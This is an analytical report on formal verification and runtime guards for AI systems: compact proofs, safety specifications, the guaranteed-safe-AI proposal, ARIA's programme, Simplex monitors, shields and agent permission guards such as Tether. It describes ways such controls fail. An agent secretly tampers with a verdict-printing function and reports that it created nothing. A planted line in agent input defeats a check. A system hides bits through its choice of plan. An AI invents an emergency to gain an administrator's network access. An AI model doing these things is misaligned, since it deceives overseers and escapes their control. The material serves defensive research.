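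They then trained a substitute for one layer with verification in mind, which cut the guaranteed maximum difference by about 90%. Even so, they could identify only two or three of its 20 most active components that would provably stay among the top 20. They attribute this partly to GPT-2's sensitivity to small changes in wording. An auditor who relied on these components to detect dangerous requests could therefore miss one that has been paraphrased.

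### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations to shorten proofs. They studied small transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers, and tried to prove a lower limit on how often the model is right. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program *V* that receives the model's parameters θ and an explanation *E*, and must satisfy

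*V*(θ, *E*) ≤ the model's true accuracy

The inequality has to hold even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation only makes the guaranteed accuracy low.

The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input, which gives the exact figure. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible inputs, or nearly 17 million. With ten numbers there would be about 10^18, so this method soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer.

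A shorter proof can use the explanation that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it:

1. For each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, calculate how much more attention the larger one gets.
2. For each number, calculate how strongly attention to it favours the right answer over the others.
3. Work out how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case, and count only inputs on which the right answer must still win.

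Taking the worst case at each step separately requires far fewer calculations, but it counts some correct answers as possible mistakes, because those worst cases may never occur together. A model that is right 99.9% of the time might get a guarantee of only 80% accuracy. Gross and colleagues tried many such proofs and found that a better understanding of the model allowed shorter proofs. They also found that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees, so the tightness of a guarantee can be used to judge the explanation behind it.

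Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. An explanation never describes a network perfectly, and the proof has to assume that all the leftover errors push in the worst direction. A hundred errors of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1, although the total would typically be about 0.1 if their directions were random. The gap grows with the size of the network, so proofs about large models could easily guarantee nothing. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens. They studied only one-layer models on a simple task, and could not shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

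Later work has extended the idea, but still on small problems. Wu and colleagues (2024) applied it to networks that learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a list. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) takes the part of a transformer that seems to perform a particular task and considers only a finite set of inputs and possible answers. An automatic solver can then prove, for example, that this part chooses the same answer as the full model on every input in the set, or that removing a certain connection would change an answer.

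## Can the properties people want from a learned system be written down?

A compiler is unusually easy to specify. Its input and output are both programs, in languages whose meaning people have defined mathematically, so CompCert's developers could define a correct translation as a program that does only what the source program allows. For a network that detects pedestrians, the input is a grid of pixels and the output is a claim about a street. Nobody has a mathematical definition of which grids show a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers train networks for such tasks instead of writing out the rule.

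The difficulty of writing down a property comes from the task rather than from training. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automatic tool wrote Python code for the algorithm it found in the network, and his team proved in Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training examples. The team could state that theorem because addition already had a definition.

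For pedestrians, engineers have only examples that people have labelled. "Agree with the labels on these 50,000 images" is perfectly precise, but a program that simply stored the images and their labels would satisfy it, and could give any answer at all to the next image. The engineers actually want

*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every image *x* that the camera might produce

where *h*(*x*) is the answer a careful person would give. People can work out *h* for one image at a time by looking at it. That is enough for testing, but a proof needs a definition of *h*.

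### Recognising a pedestrian

Engineers can replace *h* with something they can define. Local robustness compares the network's answers with each other, so it needs no definition of a pedestrian. A more ambitious statement uses a simulator, in which the engineers decide where each person stands:

for every simulated scene *s* with a person within 30 metres, the detector reports a person in the image of *s*

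This specification leaves out everything the engineers didn't think to simulate, such as someone carrying a mattress or a child dressed as a dinosaur. A detector could also satisfy it by reporting a person in every image, and then the car would never move. The engineers can add a rule against false alarms, but the detector may still rely on a quirk in how the simulator draws shadows and fail on a real street.

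Another approach is to specify how the car moves, which matters more than what the detector reports. For example, the specification could require that the car can always stop before anyone nearby could reach its path. Suppose people can run at 3 metres per second, and the brakes take half a second to respond and then reduce the car's speed by 5 metres per second every second. Someone standing 2 metres from the car's path could reach it in 0.67 seconds. That leaves 0.17 seconds of braking, enough to stop from about 3 kilometres per hour, so the car would have to pass people on the pavement at less than walking pace.

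Engineers can avoid this by assuming that people on pavements usually stay there. The proof then depends on a guess about behaviour, which can change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of drivers who become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to the cars. A safety record from before that change would no longer apply.

### Answering honestly

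Accuracy is fairly easy to specify for questions with agreed answers, but someone who repeats a mistake from a textbook is inaccurate and still honest. A definition closer to honesty would be

if the system asserts *p*, then the system believes *p*

Proving that a system doesn't lie requires a formal way to read its beliefs from its parameters and calculations. Dalrymple and colleagues note that this is difficult for systems whose inner workings people don't understand. Researchers could train a second network to read the beliefs, but the theorem would then be about the second network's output. If developers then trained the system until the second network detected no lies, the system might only learn to represent its beliefs in a way that the second network misses.

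Even if a tool could read a system's beliefs perfectly, checking that the system never asserts anything it disbelieves would not ensure that its answers are useful or that they don't mislead. A system that answered every question with "Paris is in France" would pass. A more useful system could pass and still mislead people with true statements, as a seller would by saying that no customer has ever complained about a car's brakes when nobody has bought the car. Ruling this out requires a description of what listeners will conclude from an answer, which varies from one listener to another.

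### Not helping to cause harm

A rule that a system must never print a DNA sequence from a certain list is easy to formalise, but it allows a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list. A broader rule would limit the effect on the world. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the British agency ARIA, suggests an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. One way to write this is

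P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ δ

where δ is a small number that people choose. Now imagine two chatbots that would both give a poisoner the same instructions. If either one stayed silent, the poisoner would ask the other, so neither raises the probability of harm. Each satisfies the rule while helping the poisoner.

A system that never does anything also satisfies the rule, with a difference of zero, even when someone asks whether two medicines are dangerous to take together and gets no reply.

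The formula also leaves "harm" undefined. Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague concept, with borderline cases on which people disagree. They add that whether a chatbot's advice will be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. It may also depend on other conversations, since someone can divide a dangerous project into ten harmless-looking questions and ask each in a separate conversation.

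### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless think that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their proposal, which they call guaranteed safe AI, has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. This is an environment model with the system's surroundings, and often people, included.
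- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system or one of its outputs meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model allows the specification to refer to outcomes. A sorting program's specification needs to describe only the input and the output, but whether an instruction to a power station causes a blackout depends on the rest of the grid.

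Suppose an AI system plans how to send electricity along a line that can safely carry 100 megawatts. The world model gives the load from other users as between 60 and 80 megawatts but doesn't assign probabilities within that range. If the system proposes to send another 15 megawatts, the total will be between 75 and 95, so the verifier accepts the plan. If it proposes 25, the total could reach 105, so the verifier rejects the plan, although the true total might well have been 95. Neither check requires information about how the AI system arrived at the plan.

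A model like this is called a sound overapproximation. It includes everything that can happen and perhaps some things that can't. It can leave the exact load unspecified and still support a valid proof, as long as the load stays between 60 and 80.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels:

| Part | Lower level | Middle level | Higher level |
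|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
| Specification | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | 4: logical rules that use trained networks for some human concepts | 7: a complete account of everything people might want |
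| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6–7: an estimate that approaches a correct limit with more computation | 8–9: a proved limit on a probability |

Engineers can mix levels, for example by modelling a sensor very rigorously and the people around it less so. They can also allow for a world model that is sometimes wrong. If the chance of an error in the model is at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps will really be safe with a probability of at least

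(1 − ε)^*n*

With ε at one in a million and one step per second, this is about 92% after a day and 55% after a week. Short plans that the verifier checks repeatedly are therefore easier to defend individually, but the risk still builds up over long use. Someone also has to estimate ε, which is hard for situations that have never occurred.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridges to argue for theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. This is a good argument for modelling but a weaker one for proof, because engineers achieved most of that improvement with estimates and generous safety margins.

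### The case that only proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro, who also signed the 2024 proposal, had made a stronger claim in 2023. They argued in *Provably safe systems* that the computations of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human ability at most tasks, are dangerous only when they lead to harmful actions. People could therefore model physical, digital and social systems precisely and limit what actions can occur. Even an AI system that nobody understands could be required to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends. Drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips would not operate without such proofs, so a terrorist group planning to release a virus would be blocked at every stage.

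They wanted people to be extremely confident in safety beforehand, and distinguished this from the world merely turning out to be safe. Their argument relies on the fact that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But a proof shows only that something is impossible in a model, and models leave things out, as the row-hammer attack showed. A very capable AI system would presumably be good at finding these omissions, so the intelligence that makes proof attractive would also make mistakes in the model more dangerous.

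In his talk, Tegmark proposed banning AGI that has no quantitative safety bounds, just as the law bans the sale of drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring quantitative evidence more than requiring proofs.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

An early objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, was that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer. Existing theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Biology and human behaviour pose a harder problem.

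In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that predicting precisely whether a new virus will harm people, for example, would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proofs about biology would need something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

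Dickson also argued that even if the model existed, the data about initial conditions would be missing. Google researchers needed 1.4 petabytes to map a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole organ. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes, and a snapshot of its structure would still not be a prediction of what the person will do.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, answers both critics. It replies to Dickson that safety often requires only a limit on what can happen, which takes much less data than an exact forecast. To show that a virus can't infect people, researchers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and prove that no pair lets the virus in, without simulating the rest of the body. The check would also forbid some useful gene therapies, and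 the co-author concedes that the wider defence against dangerous viruses, which would build on this check, is too hard for current capabilities.

This weakens Dickson's argument about complete simulations and data, but it replaces "harmless" with "cannot enter a human cell". A DNA sequence could pass the check and still contain a toxin gene, which somebody could put into bacteria. Every other route to harm needs its own model and check.

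Whether useful limits exist depends on the task, and in the electricity example a simple range was enough. Some critics doubt that they exist at all, and a reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the claim that they do "risible". The same reader added that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if its safety were really guaranteed. That complaint seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model and it makes sense to check whether the world still matches that model.

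Human behaviour is much harder to put limits on. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing a person by a set of possible behaviours and proving that the system is safe for all of them. This approach made the car slow to 3 kilometres per hour beside a pavement. For a chatbot the result would be worse, because someone might respond to almost any message by doing something terrible. If the set includes such responses, almost no message can be proved safe, but leaving them out means assuming much of what the proof was supposed to show. In another comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, someone asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it.

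The reply largely concedes this point. The proponent who wrote it does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open a domain to specify safety formally. The approach suits subjects that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Two of the three cases above, honest answers and harmful advice, are therefore mostly outside what this proponent hopes to guarantee.

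Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that any plan for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be inside the AI system, in a form no person can audit.

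### Does the proof describe this machine?

Dickson raised another problem that would remain even with a perfect world model. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a valid proof that it can't produce anything dangerous. The buyer still has to check that the machine matches the one in the proof, with the same circuits and no hidden additions, which might mean taking it apart. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine running it at all.

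The co-author replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system and show that nobody has changed it since. These methods work well for software, where a short code can identify an exact sequence of bytes. They help less with manufacturing defects, because a maker can attach a genuine digital signature to a faulty chip. The co-author acknowledges that people also need hardware they can trust. Dickson seems right that guarantees about physical machines will need inspections as well as proofs.

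A system can also meet a specification while using the choices it leaves open for another purpose. If 1,024 plans are all acceptable, an AI system can send a hidden ten-bit message through its choice of plan. The reply suggests requiring a proof that the accepted solution is the only one that meets the specification. The system could then only give that solution or withhold it, which limits the hidden message to one bit. Many useful tasks have more than one good solution, so engineers would have to add requirements until only one solution qualified, or accept that more than one bit could leak.

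### What ARIA's programme has produced

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

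ARIA had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he cancelled the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed because he now expected general AI models to gain many of the same abilities anyway. The £18 million went towards mathematical tools instead.

ARIA then cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect anyone from a model that people can run without it. Ammann also wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely in the near term.

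The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove properties of real software and hardware. Their goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. When Ammann invited applications for this money in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, she said that teams would work in eight-week sprints and that independent attackers would test the results of each sprint.

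So far the programme has mostly produced foundations. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theory projects, some finished and others still running, that together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those chains, and is now testing AI tools with companies. In May 2026 Ammann still described deployed systems with quantitative guarantees as something the programme hoped to deliver.

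ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and does not say that specifying physical systems proved impossible. Grids, clinical trials and medical devices remain on its list for later, but the funding has moved towards software, where people have decades of practice stating what they want. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and says getting these right for real systems "remains genuinely hard".

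### Specifications with probabilities

A specification can allow a small chance of failure, so a system that is never perfectly safe can still be proved to meet it. For example, it might require the chance of overloading a power line in any year to stay below one in a million. The 2024 proposal explicitly includes limits like this one, although Dickson complained that advocates of guaranteed safety wanted failure rates of zero.

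Somebody still has to choose the limit and decide what to count. For example, a rule that households may lose power for at most one hour a year on average would allow a grid to cut off 1% of them for 100 hours each. Dalrymple and colleagues think such choices should ideally come from collective deliberation. ARIA has funded work on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification, including bargaining methods for combining their preferences.

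Probabilities can also express doubt about the specification. If nobody is sure which of two definitions of harm is right, engineers can require a plan to satisfy both, or they can weight each definition by how likely it seems to be right and limit the average risk. Requiring both may rule out nearly every plan. With weights, a definition that most people consider unlikely has little influence, even if it turns out to be correct.

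### Specifications learned from people

A formal rule can rely on a trained network to identify something that nobody can define. At level 4 of the scheme for specifications, engineers might write "never exceed 10 kilometres per hour within 5 metres of a person" in logic and have a network determine what counts as a person. They could then prove that the car obeys the rule whenever the network recognises someone. The network is then part of the trusted base, so if it fails to recognise a person in a wheelchair, the car can hit that person even though the theorem is true.

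The danger increases when an AI system searches for plans that a learned specification accepts, just as it does when a prover searches for soundness bugs. A network trained on human judgements probably has many more mistakes to find than a small proof checker does.

People also have to decide whose judgements to use and what to do when those judgements conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that harm could be defined by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. But a network can learn only from the judgements of actual people, about cases that somebody thought to show them.

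### Narrow prohibitions

Engineers can list states that a system must never enter, without describing everything people value. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicts that most specifications will work this way, with separate requirements for how well the system does its job. A rule such as "The line never carries more than 100 megawatts" is short enough for people to check, as is seL4's rule that no program can change another's data without permission.

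Another advantage of such prohibitions, which Dalrymple and colleagues build into their proposal, is that a system can satisfy them completely. Once the load is below 100 megawatts, the system gains nothing by reducing it further, whereas a system with a goal such as making people as happy as possible always has a reason to go further, including in ways that nobody intended.

Many narrow specifications could together cover a lot of useful work, though the critic who asked about human psychology also asked what share of the economy that work represents. People have to choose what to prohibit, and the system may do anything they forget to prohibit. For example, a plan could keep every power line below its limit by cutting off a hospital.

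## Can verified software limit what an unverified AI component does?

Engineers who can't prove much about a trained network can still prove things about the software around it. That software can check each answer before anyone uses it, overrule dangerous actions, or restrict access to files, networks and machines. The seL4 compartments on Boeing's helicopter restricted access, while the gatekeeper in the proposal for guaranteed safe AI would check each plan. Engineers then need to prove a theorem only about a fairly small program, however large the network is.

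### Answers that come with evidence

A certifying algorithm returns a witness with each answer, which is extra data that makes the answer easy to check. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013), in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, use the greatest common divisor as an example. Suppose an untrusted program returns 6 for the numbers 84 and 30. Two divisions confirm that 6 divides both, but a larger number might do so too. The program therefore also returns −1 and 3, because

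(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6

Any number that divides 84 and 30 also divides the left side of this equation. It must then divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6.

A checker can be much simpler than the program it checks. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, has a program for matching, which means pairing up items that are linked, such as applicants and the jobs they applied for. Its description and code take 15 pages, and the checker takes one. Kurt Mehlhorn, one of the researchers, used to tell people they could assume such simple checkers were correct. When the team verified this one, they found it never checked whether the proposed pairs were linked, so it could have accepted a matching that gave people jobs they had not applied for.

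If the program makes a mistake or can't produce a valid witness, the checker rejects its output and the user gets no answer. That is acceptable for a calculation someone can repeat, but not for steering a car.

Claims that something doesn't exist need more elaborate evidence. A route between two towns is easy to check, whereas the witness that no route exists is a group of towns that includes only one of the two and has no road leading out. For logical problems the witness is a proof. Consider these four conditions:

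1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

If *x* were false, condition 1 would require *y* and condition 2 would forbid it, so *x* must be true. But then condition 3 requires *y* and condition 4 forbids it, so no solution exists. An untrusted solver can list which conditions to combine and in what order, so the checker doesn't have to search. These lists can be large. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks*, a 2015 paper, describes a verified checker designed to work from a 27-gigabyte log of an untrusted search.

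In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents build verified checkers for the solvers that many verification tools rely on. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed only the specifications. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 "no solution" answers that Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, had relied on for 20 packages of code. Checking them took about as long as the original verification. For another kind of solver, the checkers accepted the evidence from 15,662 of 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid proof. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. Four of the solvers, including Z3, had reported that a solvable problem had no solution.

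The weak points were around the verified checkers. In one test, the agents changed a checker so that it printed "verified" whenever it rejected a proof. The altered program still passed verification because the theorem did not cover the line that prints the verdict. Philipp's team of agents then extended the theorem to cover that line. Another agent, told to attack the system, tampered with the function that prints the verdict and reported that it had created nothing.

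### Which answers a program can check

| Task | Evidence | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|
| Factor a number | The factors | Multiplies them |
| Decide whether roads connect all the towns | A tree of roads that reaches every town, or a group of towns with no road out | Follows the roads |
| Show that a puzzle has no solution | A list of deductions | Checks each one |
| Show that a program never crashes | A formal proof | Applies the rules of the logic |
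| Find the pedestrians in a photograph | None that settles the matter | |
| Advise a patient | None that settles the matter | |

Only the first four tasks already have a precise specification, so output checking leaves out much of what engineers use trained networks for. Output checking works very well when a network writes software, as with Claude's proofs about OSS-Fuzz libraries.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how a computer could accept programs from strangers on this basis. Their method, proof-carrying code, works as follows:

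1. The host computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example about which memory a program may read.
2. The producer supplies a program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host checks that the proof is valid and is about this program and this policy.
4. If so, the host runs the program at full speed without monitoring it.

They tried this on packet filters, small programs that select network messages inside an operating-system kernel. Each proof had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than filters made safe by other methods. The main difficulty was producing the proofs, which AI has since made much easier.

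*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes something similar for the actions of AI agents. An agent would attach a short certificate to each action, and the recipient could check it without repeating the agent's work or seeing its private data. A certificate could establish that a payment is below a limit and goes to an approved account, but not that the payment is a good idea.

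### A simple controller in reserve

A moving machine needs a fallback when a check fails. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a simple controller takes over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) describe the architecture's three parts in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*: an unverified high-performance controller, a safe controller that may do little more than stop the machine, and a monitor that switches between them.

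The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. Engineers therefore define a set *R* of recoverable states, from which the safe controller can always keep the machine safe, and prove three things:

- The machine starts in *R*.
- The monitor allows an action from the network only if the next state will also be in *R*.
- Whenever the monitor refuses, the safe controller's action keeps the machine in *R*.

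Being in *R* is then an invariant, like the one in the sorting loop, and it holds whatever the network does.

Suppose a network drives a car towards a stationary obstacle, and the safe controller simply brakes. The car may take half a second to start slowing down, including the time between checks, and then loses 5 metres per second every second. At a speed of *v* metres per second, the monitor requires

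0.5*v* + *v*² / (2 × 5) ≤ distance to the obstacle

At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the car needs 50 metres to stop, 10 to react and 40 to brake. When the obstacle is 30 metres away, the speed limit has fallen to 15 metres per second, because at that speed the car needs 7.5 metres to react and 22.5 to brake. The network's driving is unrestricted below the limit.

Now suppose rain halves the braking to 2.5 metres per second every second. Stopping from 20 metres per second takes 10 + 80 = 90 metres, but a monitor that still assumes a dry road allows that speed at 50. The car covers 10 metres before it starts to slow, brakes for the other 40, and hits the obstacle at

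√(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40) ≈ 14 metres per second

or about 51 kilometres per hour. The monitor's code is correct and its proof is valid, but the environment model is false.

| Assumed road | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Speed limit 50 m from an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 5 | 50 m | 20 m/s |
| Wet | 2.5 | 90 m | 14.6 m/s |
| Icy | 1 | 210 m | 9.5 m/s |

A monitor that always assumes the road is icy keeps the car safe on all three roads, but on the dry one it holds the car to less than half the speed limit needed for safety. A monitor can instead estimate the conditions, and the guarantee then becomes a probability. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) derives a guarantee of this kind for machines whose behaviour changes in ways the controller can't observe directly. If no action passes the check, the method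 tries several and takes the one with the largest predicted safety margin, but that action may still be unsafe.

An accident now seems to require both a bad decision by the network and a fault in the monitor, but training can make the two more likely to occur together. If a network earns rewards for arriving early and trains with a monitor that wrongly permits high speeds on wet roads, it will tend to learn to drive fast on wet roads. Multiplying the two probabilities, as Littlewood and Rushby did for a possibly perfect component, could therefore underestimate the risk.

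### What caution costs

The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle, and it can't take this from the network it checks. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) use a simpler detector that relies on a laser scanner. At distance *x*, the detector is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the detection method. From this they derive a top speed at which the car can always stop in time.

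They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each arrangement:

| Controller | Obstacle in the car's lane | Routes finished with an obstacle in the next lane | Time when finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Crashed every time | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Strict monitor | Never crashed | 10% | 15.3 s |
| Monitor that uses lane markings | Never crashed | 70% | 15.1 s |

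The strict monitor has no information about lanes, so it brakes for any obstacle close to the car's path. Neither guarded car reached its destination when an obstacle was in its lane, because each test ended once the car had stopped. In a separate simulation, a planner that could change its route when it received information about the obstacle finished 29 of 39 runs.

The better monitor takes the lane markings from the network. Bansal and colleagues argue that this preserves the guarantee, because finding lanes is independent of finding obstacles and a car that can't find its lane is in danger anyway. They acknowledge that the risk rises somewhat if both functions fail. In their test, one network did both jobs using the same sensors, so a joint failure seems quite possible. The guarantee also assumes that obstacles are stationary and that the sensors and brakes work. The tests were run in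 clear weather on good roads.

Engineers can recover some of the lost performance by proving more about the safe controller. If their proof covers recovery from only a small set of states, the monitor has to intervene early. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a mobile robot that chooses between several safe controllers according to the situation, which leaves the unverified controller more freedom. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

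### An attack on the limits of a fighter jet

Aircraft have used guards of this kind for years. One system for military jets compares the aircraft's path with the terrain and, if it predicts a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Flying into the ground has been the leading cause of deaths in F-16s.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights in September 2024 that tested a less abrupt guard on a modified F-16. The guard repeatedly calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, started now, would keep the aircraft within its limits. As the margin shrinks, it blends more of that manoeuvre into the pilot's commands. The blend can range from full pilot control to full backup control.

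A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, location and acceleration. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, and the jet never crossed an altitude limit or entered the forbidden airspace. But it exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g. The guard's commands stayed within the limit, but the machinery that carried them out behaved in a more complicated way than in the model. A small safety margin or a better model would have prevented this.

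The guard handles commands from a human and an AI system the same way, so the result is relevant to both. However, an AI pilot could practise against the guard millions of times in a simulator and find combinations of commands that no test pilot thought of.

### Learning behind a shield

Without protection, a system trained by reinforcement learning may have to cause accidents to learn to avoid them. A shield blocks any action that would leave the chance of an accident above a threshold, even if the system were as careful as possible afterwards. Engineers calculate this chance for each action in each situation, using a model of the environment. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) points out that a shield works with any learning method, because it only filters the actions that the learner proposes.

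*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in a simulated world where an agent has to cross a slippery floor beside lava. With a shield, the agent earned high rewards early and had few accidents, while without one it learned to earn reasonable rewards but kept falling into the lava throughout training. Software generated the shield's model directly from the simulated world, an advantage that a real robot's shield would lack.

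### Permissions for agents that use computers

A monitor is useless if the component it monitors can switch it off. Nesti and colleagues ran their network under Linux in one compartment and the monitor and safe controller in another, on the same chip. If the isolation between the compartments holds, an attacker who takes over Linux can't reach the monitor. The monitor can also switch to the safe controller when the network's output arrives too late. Nesti and colleagues tested this setup on a balancing pendulum and a small rover.

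An agent that writes software or handles email is harder to confine because it needs access to files and websites to be useful. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a guard that follows information as an agent moves it around:

1. The agent uploads a report to a website. The report is public, so Tether allows this.
2. The agent copies a confidential inventory into the report. Tether allows this too, but now labels the report as sensitive.
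3. The agent repeats the upload command. Tether blocks it.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network messages, and makes the results permanent only if the policy allows everything the command did. Sistla and colleagues proved in Lean that their policy enforces seven rules, such as keeping secret data on the machine, over any number of steps.

The proof is about abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload". Unproved code has to recognise these in the low-level requests that programs make to the operating system. The team had an AI agent attack an early version, and 40% of the attacks succeeded through gaps in that code. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded.

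The team then replayed recorded runs from two collections of programming and administration tasks. These are the results for runs in which Tether could model every action:

| Guard | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% of 344 | 4.7% of 1,590 |
| Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

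The team refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so Tether may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Stopping even 4.7% of harmless runs is a lot when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is harmful, Tether will stop about 47 harmless runs for each harmful one.

A guard that checks an agent's history also needs a reliable record of it. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) applied five general rules, such as "no payment without earlier approval", to recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The records contained no approvals, so every payment looked unapproved.

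Checking where the payee's details came from was a better way to tell which runs were attacks. But an attacker could defeat a simple version of this check by planting one line in something the agent would read. The check then missed 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the details to come from the correct lookup prevented this without adding false alarms. Because the team replayed old runs, they couldn't measure how many tasks a live guard would have spoiled.

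Guards sometimes make agents more useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks before each action can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they stop it from silently corrupting data in ways that make the task impossible to finish.

### What isolation cannot prevent

An agent can do harm without breaking any rule about access. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by understanding their content. For example, an agent may make a harmful change to a program it has permission to edit, and the damage comes later, when someone runs the program. Forbidding the edit would make the agent useless for programming. Another 36.3% and 71.5% of runs, respectively, involved databases or background processes, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail.

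Restricting the output more tightly removes some risks and leaves others. A system on a sealed computer that could only answer "approve" or "reject" when engineers submitted a bridge design couldn't send out a stolen file or attack another machine. But if it approved a bad design and the engineers trusted it, the bridge may collapse, however good the isolation was.

A system that can write to people can also ask them to do what it is not allowed to do itself. It might describe an emergency to persuade an administrator to give it network access. seL4's integrity theorem would still hold, because the administrator authorised the access.

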